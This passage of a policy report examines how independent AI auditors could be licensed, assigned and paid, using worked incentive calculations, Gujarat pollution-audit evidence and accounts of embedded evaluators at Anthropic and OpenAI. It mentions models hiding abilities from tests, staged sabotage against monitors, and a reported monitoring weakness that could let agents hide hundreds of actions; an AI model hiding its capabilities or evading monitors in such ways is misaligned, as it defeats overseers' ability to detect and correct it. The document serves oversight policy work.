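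The recommendations have no legal force. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, California could not impose most of these duties. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) wrote that the draft preceding the bill was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its override of state laws.

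### How a licensor could tell good verifiers from bad

Supporters of licensing are only partly right that a government can judge a few verifiers more easily than it can judge AI itself. To decide whether "every element" of a plan is adequate, an official has to know whether its tests would catch a model that hides its abilities, and that takes nearly as much expertise as doing the verifier's job.

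A practical examination would help more than a written plan. A government institute could prepare 20 models, hide a serious flaw in ten of them, and ask applicants to identify the flawed ones. To pass, an applicant would have to find at least eight of the ten and wrongly flag no more than two of the sound models.

| Applicant | Flaws it finds | Sound models it accuses | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
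| Strong | 90% | 10% | 86% |
| Mediocre | 58% | 10% | 13% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 0.3% |

The mediocre applicant finds flaws at the same rate as the best-equipped automated auditors in the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues. An examination of this size would distinguish this applicant from a strong one fairly well, although artificial flaws may differ from real ones. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor SB 813 requires such an examination, but the agencies could add one through their rules. The institute would need new models for each examination, since applicants might learn about the old ones.

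Fathom would also hold verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes, but when disasters are rare, outcomes are a weak measure of a verifier's care. Suppose a careful verifier's clients have a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe and a lenient verifier's clients have a 2% chance. After five years, the careful verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 90% chance. A licensor that waited for outcomes would probably learn nothing until after a catastrophe. It would do better to track smaller failures, such as bugs that reached customers or incidents that a verifier's tests should have predicted, and to inspect finished audits as the PCAOB does.

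Removing a bad verifier may be hard even with good evidence. If the country has only two IVOs and one loses its licence, its clients have to move to the other, which may not have enough staff. The FRONTIER Act does not mention a transition period. US accounting has a similar problem, because the collapse of Arthur Andersen left only four very large firms. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report yearly on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence. That would help Congress notice a shortage but would not by itself produce more verifiers.

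### Speed and democratic control

Private verifiers can probably change their tests faster than a government can change its rules. A verifier that finds a new way for models to evade a monitor could add it to its tests the same week, while US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and take comments before changing a requirement. International standards are even slower. ISO and IEC published their requirements for certifiers 19 months after the standard those certifiers apply.

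The drawback of that speed is that the public has no chance to object to an IVO's private method, which has much of the effect of a regulation if it determines whether a model is safe enough. The Chamber of Commerce raised this problem about California's proposed commission, and asked how the commission's standards would relate to the state's rules on public comment, evidence and judicial review. The concern applies more strongly to a private company.

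A reasonable division of responsibility would let elected officials and their agencies decide how much risk is acceptable, and let verifiers choose how to measure it. For example, a legislature or regulator might set the share of staged sabotage that a monitor must catch, while verifiers could design new kinds of sabotage every week. The November recommendations come close to this. The FRONTIER Act would put its licensing rules through public comment, but it does not require the government to publish an applicant's plan. Publishing everything in the plan except the test material would let outside researchers point out weak methods before anyone relied on them.

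### Licences across borders

A frontier model is usually available in many countries, and its developer would rather not repeat the same assessment in each. Accreditation reduces this duplication better than the other designs. EU countries must accept one another's accreditations if the accreditation bodies have passed peer evaluation, and similar agreements exist worldwide. SB 813 directs California's agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards and, where practicable, to accept reports prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act has no procedure for recognising foreign verifiers.

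Mutual recognition works best if both sides measure the same thing. A finding that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk would not show that the developer had met its commitments under the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Act lets bodies from outside the EU do the work of notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU, but notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models. Recognition could start with narrower results; for example, a European regulator might accept an American IVO's count of missed faults and apply its own limit.

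Regulators would also want to see how the IVO arrived at that count. For years, China refused to let the PCAOB inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Congress threatened in 2020 to ban trading in those companies' shares, and the inspectors gained full access two years later. A government that treats training records as a security matter could refuse in the same way. The FRONTIER Act would give US officials the unredacted assessments and supporting material, but it does not provide for sharing them with a foreign regulator.

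## Choosing, paying and protecting auditors

A licence determines who may work as an auditor, but someone still has to choose and pay the auditor for each developer. In Illinois the developer will do both, and under California's voluntary scheme a verifier may charge the company it assesses. An auditor that depends on its client in this way can gain from being lenient, even without taking a bribe.

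### What a lenient report is worth

Suppose the auditor of the code-writing model makes a profit of $1 million a year from the developer and hopes to keep the contract for another five years. It has found that the supervisor missed four planted faults and never checked the thirteenth release. If it reports this plainly, the chance that the developer replaces it rises by 40 percentage points. On average, the honest report costs the auditor:

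0.40 × $5 million = $2 million

A lenient report costs the auditor something only if somebody finds out. Say there is a 2% chance that a fault causes visible harm and investigators trace it back to the audit, and that the auditor then loses $10 million in fines, damages and other clients:

0.02 × $10 million = $0.2 million

In this invented example, leniency is worth $1.8 million more to the auditor than honesty. Honesty would pay better only if the penalty exceeded $100 million, which would bankrupt most AI evaluators, or if the chance of exposure exceeded 20%. Real auditors face a similar imbalance, because the next fee is due soon and the penalty may never come.

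The auditor could be lenient without lying, by planting faults that are slightly easier to spot or accepting the manager's view that the thirteenth release was too small to count. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both of the state's new auditor laws, hears from evaluators that they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

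### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to change this incentive comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors, who measure emissions in three seasons and report to the state regulator. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

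Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants over two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
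4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The engineers also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. When they compared their readings with the auditors', they found that 29% of the old-style audits falsely put pollution below the legal limit, often only just below. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Average pollution at the plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and it fell most at the dirtiest plants.

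Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the repeat measurements, or back-checks. In the worked example, central assignment and payment would remove the $2 million cost of honesty, and back-checks might raise the chance of exposure from 2% to 20%:

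| Arrangement | Average cost of an honest report | Average penalty for a lenient one |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $2 million | $0.2 million |
| The same, with back-checks | $2 million | $2 million |
| Regulator assigns and pays | None | $0.2 million |
| The same, with back-checks | None | $2 million |

On these numbers, assigning auditors does more than back-checks to prevent leniency, because even a small penalty deters an auditor who gains nothing by being lenient. But a developer could still offer an assigned auditor a consulting contract or a bribe, and back-checks would make accepting either one riskier.

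### Whether licensed verifiers would compete to be lenient

The same problem has appeared in finance. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so a strict audit put both fees at risk. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. According to Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, if an agency employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor.

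Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake, as one would expect if fees influenced its judgement.

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, expects AI verifiers to behave in the same way. Each would apply the minimum rules the government sets and compete on speed and cost, because a stricter verifier would lose clients. Customers might not push verifiers to be stricter. People who buy a building want strict fire codes because they don't want it to burn down, but a company that buys an AI model would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. It might even take a lenient audit as a sign that the developer had concentrated on useful features.

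Scholl also doubts that licences and penalties would help, since the rating agencies had government certification and the penalties for their mistakes came too late and were too small. Since Andersen's collapse, governments have avoided destroying the few large accounting firms that remain. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of $745,000. In the worked example, a penalty of that size would not deter leniency even if exposure were certain.

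Supporters of licensing share this worry. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping". Developers already hire evaluators, so rejecting licences would leave this incentive in place, and nobody would be able to remove a bad auditor.

Freedman is right that a licensed verifier is better than an unlicensed one with the same client. But Scholl's history suggests that a licence does little while the client can still choose another verifier, so the law should also remove that choice. Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers innovate. The Gujarat bonuses, which let auditors earn more by being accurate, show a way around this. A regulator could give more work to verifiers who find more of the hidden flaws in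 test models. Verifiers would then compete to score well on the regulator's measure instead of to please the developer, which is an improvement only if the measure is good.

### From 473 plants to a handful of developers

Random assignment is harder with few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. Freedman told NPR that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, and many of them specialise. SecureBio's biologists, for instance, would be a poor choice to examine the code-writing model's monitor. If three organisations could do that job and a regulator drew one at random each year, this year's auditor would have a 70% chance of returning within three years:

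1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70

The auditor would therefore expect to meet the developer again. The developer couldn't influence the draw, but it could decide how much to help the auditor, for instance by offering free computing or early access to its next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A law that assigned auditors without guaranteeing them access would leave the companies with much of that power.

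Back-checks should work for some AI results. Just as an engineer can measure a factory's smoke again ten days later with the same kind of instrument, a second team could run the same 299 planted faults through a stored copy of the supervisor and expect nearly the same count. This would not work for an opinion on whether a safety framework is adequate, because two careful auditors might disagree. Accuracy bonuses should therefore depend only on repeatable results.

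Accurate reports may also change developers' behaviour less than they changed the plants'. Gujarat's regulator can close a plant or have its electricity cut off, and it saves its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), found that roughly doubling government inspections, from two a year to four, did not significantly reduce pollution. It suggests this was because punishment was still several steps away. In Illinois, an auditor could truthfully report that a developer's monitor was useless, and the developer would face no penalty if it had promised nothing better.

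### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In 2026, developers still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to work inside Anthropic, test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave as intended. According to CNBC, Anthropic said in its announcement that the work was too urgent to wait for a better system, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

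Accenture has other reasons to keep Anthropic happy. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large businesses adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). A damaging report from Faculty could hurt the group's sales. Different people handle evaluation and sales, but NPR found that neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release on the evaluation work. US rules would bar an accounting firm from auditing the accounts of a company it had such a partnership with.

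METR relies on donations. It has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from advising the EU's AI Office. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC.

METR also discloses less comfortable ties to AI developers. According to NPR, METR says that free computing and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of the developers' staff work in the same building as METR, and some people on one METR project had close personal relationships with company staff. Anthropic pays Accenture and not METR, but someone who compared only the published disclosures might think METR was the more compromised of the two.

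Some nonprofit evaluators want to be paid for their work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as evaluators in established industries are. Donors have been generous to METR, but they could lose interest, and they have no duty to pay for an audit of every developer every year.

METR has obtained deeper access to Anthropic than any other evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. SecureBio, which has the lowest of three levels of access, still needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

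Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the depth of METR's access but not how METR got it, because a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot ask them to leave.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements the company signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is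 closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

Apollo has a team of six for four months. According to the terms quoted by Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will assess four claims:

- Training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

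These are good claims to audit because a single piece of contrary evidence could disprove any of them. But AI safety researchers complain that the assessors' access falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

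Evaluators' right to publish has improved since the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Under Apollo's November terms, which are close to the redaction rules in AEF-1, OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

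### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said the company gave the reason verbally as "the way I communicated with METR", with no details and nothing in writing. Balesni reports being told in the exit call that OpenAI had lost trust because Balesni was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

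OpenAI denies that safety concerns had anything to do with the firings. Its research leaders wrote in a statement, carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. The leaders declined to discuss individual cases further.

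Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the evidence. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but five weeks later it signed a new agreement with METR.

The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. An engineer at the company who knew that the code-writing model's monitor had been off for three weeks would now hesitate to tell an auditor.

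Apollo's terms do little to reassure such an engineer. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The publication rule has some merit because it keeps rumours out of the report, but the requirement to involve OpenAI prevents a private warning, which may be the most useful thing an employee can offer. METR's proposal to developers in October included private interviews with staff.

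### Comparing the remedies

A common fund would make an auditor's income depend less on its client's goodwill. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that companies and governments both contribute, Jefferson Public Radio reports. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions, which a developer could stop paying after a bad report. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $500,000 from the smallest company subject to the Illinois audit and $20 million from one with revenue of $20 billion, whatever the auditors found.

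Pooled money doesn't help much if the developer still chooses who receives it, so a change in how evaluators are paid should also change who assigns them. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published by Anthropic's Dario Amodei in June 2026, proposed compulsory testing of the largest models by a government agency, or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Such an agency could also decide which organisation tests which developer, as California's experts asked the state to consider in November. Until a legislature acts, Anthropic could let an outside body choose its next evaluator from a list of qualified ones.

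Disclosure is the easiest remedy to introduce, and Brundage and colleagues would make it mandatory for financial relationships. Readers can then discount a report, but they don't know by how much, and the auditor still has the same reasons to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer cannot shop around for an auditor who accepts less access or gives the developer a veto. Standard terms would help even without a new law, because a small evaluator could refuse a bad contract knowing that its competitors would refuse it too.

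Cooling-off periods are meant to limit conflicts of interest when people move between auditors and developers. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to go easy on it now, and a former employee may have to judge the work of friends. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for moves in both directions. But experts are scarce. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies already. Barring people from auditing a former employer for a year or two would prevent the most obvious conflicts without excluding everyone who has ever worked at a developer.

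Auditors and employees need different kinds of legal protection. For auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours that would shield good-faith research and auditing from legal action as long as the auditor followed established good practice, a condition meant to keep careless auditors liable. Employees need to know that they cannot lose their jobs for answering an auditor's questions. California's SB 53 protects frontier developers' staff who report certain dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act, but not staff who tell a private evaluator. A legislature could add accredited auditors to that list. Meanwhile, a developer could list in writing the subjects its staff may discuss with an auditor, which would also make a real leak easier to prove.

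All of this would work better with legal backing, but a legal requirement can also limit what an assessment achieves. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

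In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter asking developers to act without waiting for a law. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they want companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want each company to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff.

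Admitting several groups would provide some of the benefit of back-checks. If one evaluator reported that the monitor worked and another found that it missed 40% of staged sabotage, the first would have to explain the difference, so leniency would be risky even without a regulator. This protection would be weaker if the developer chose both groups or if both depended on it for free computing. Reuters reports that developers worry evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and each additional group increases that risk. A developer could limit the risk by giving the second group access only to the most important findings and letting that group choose which of them to repeat.
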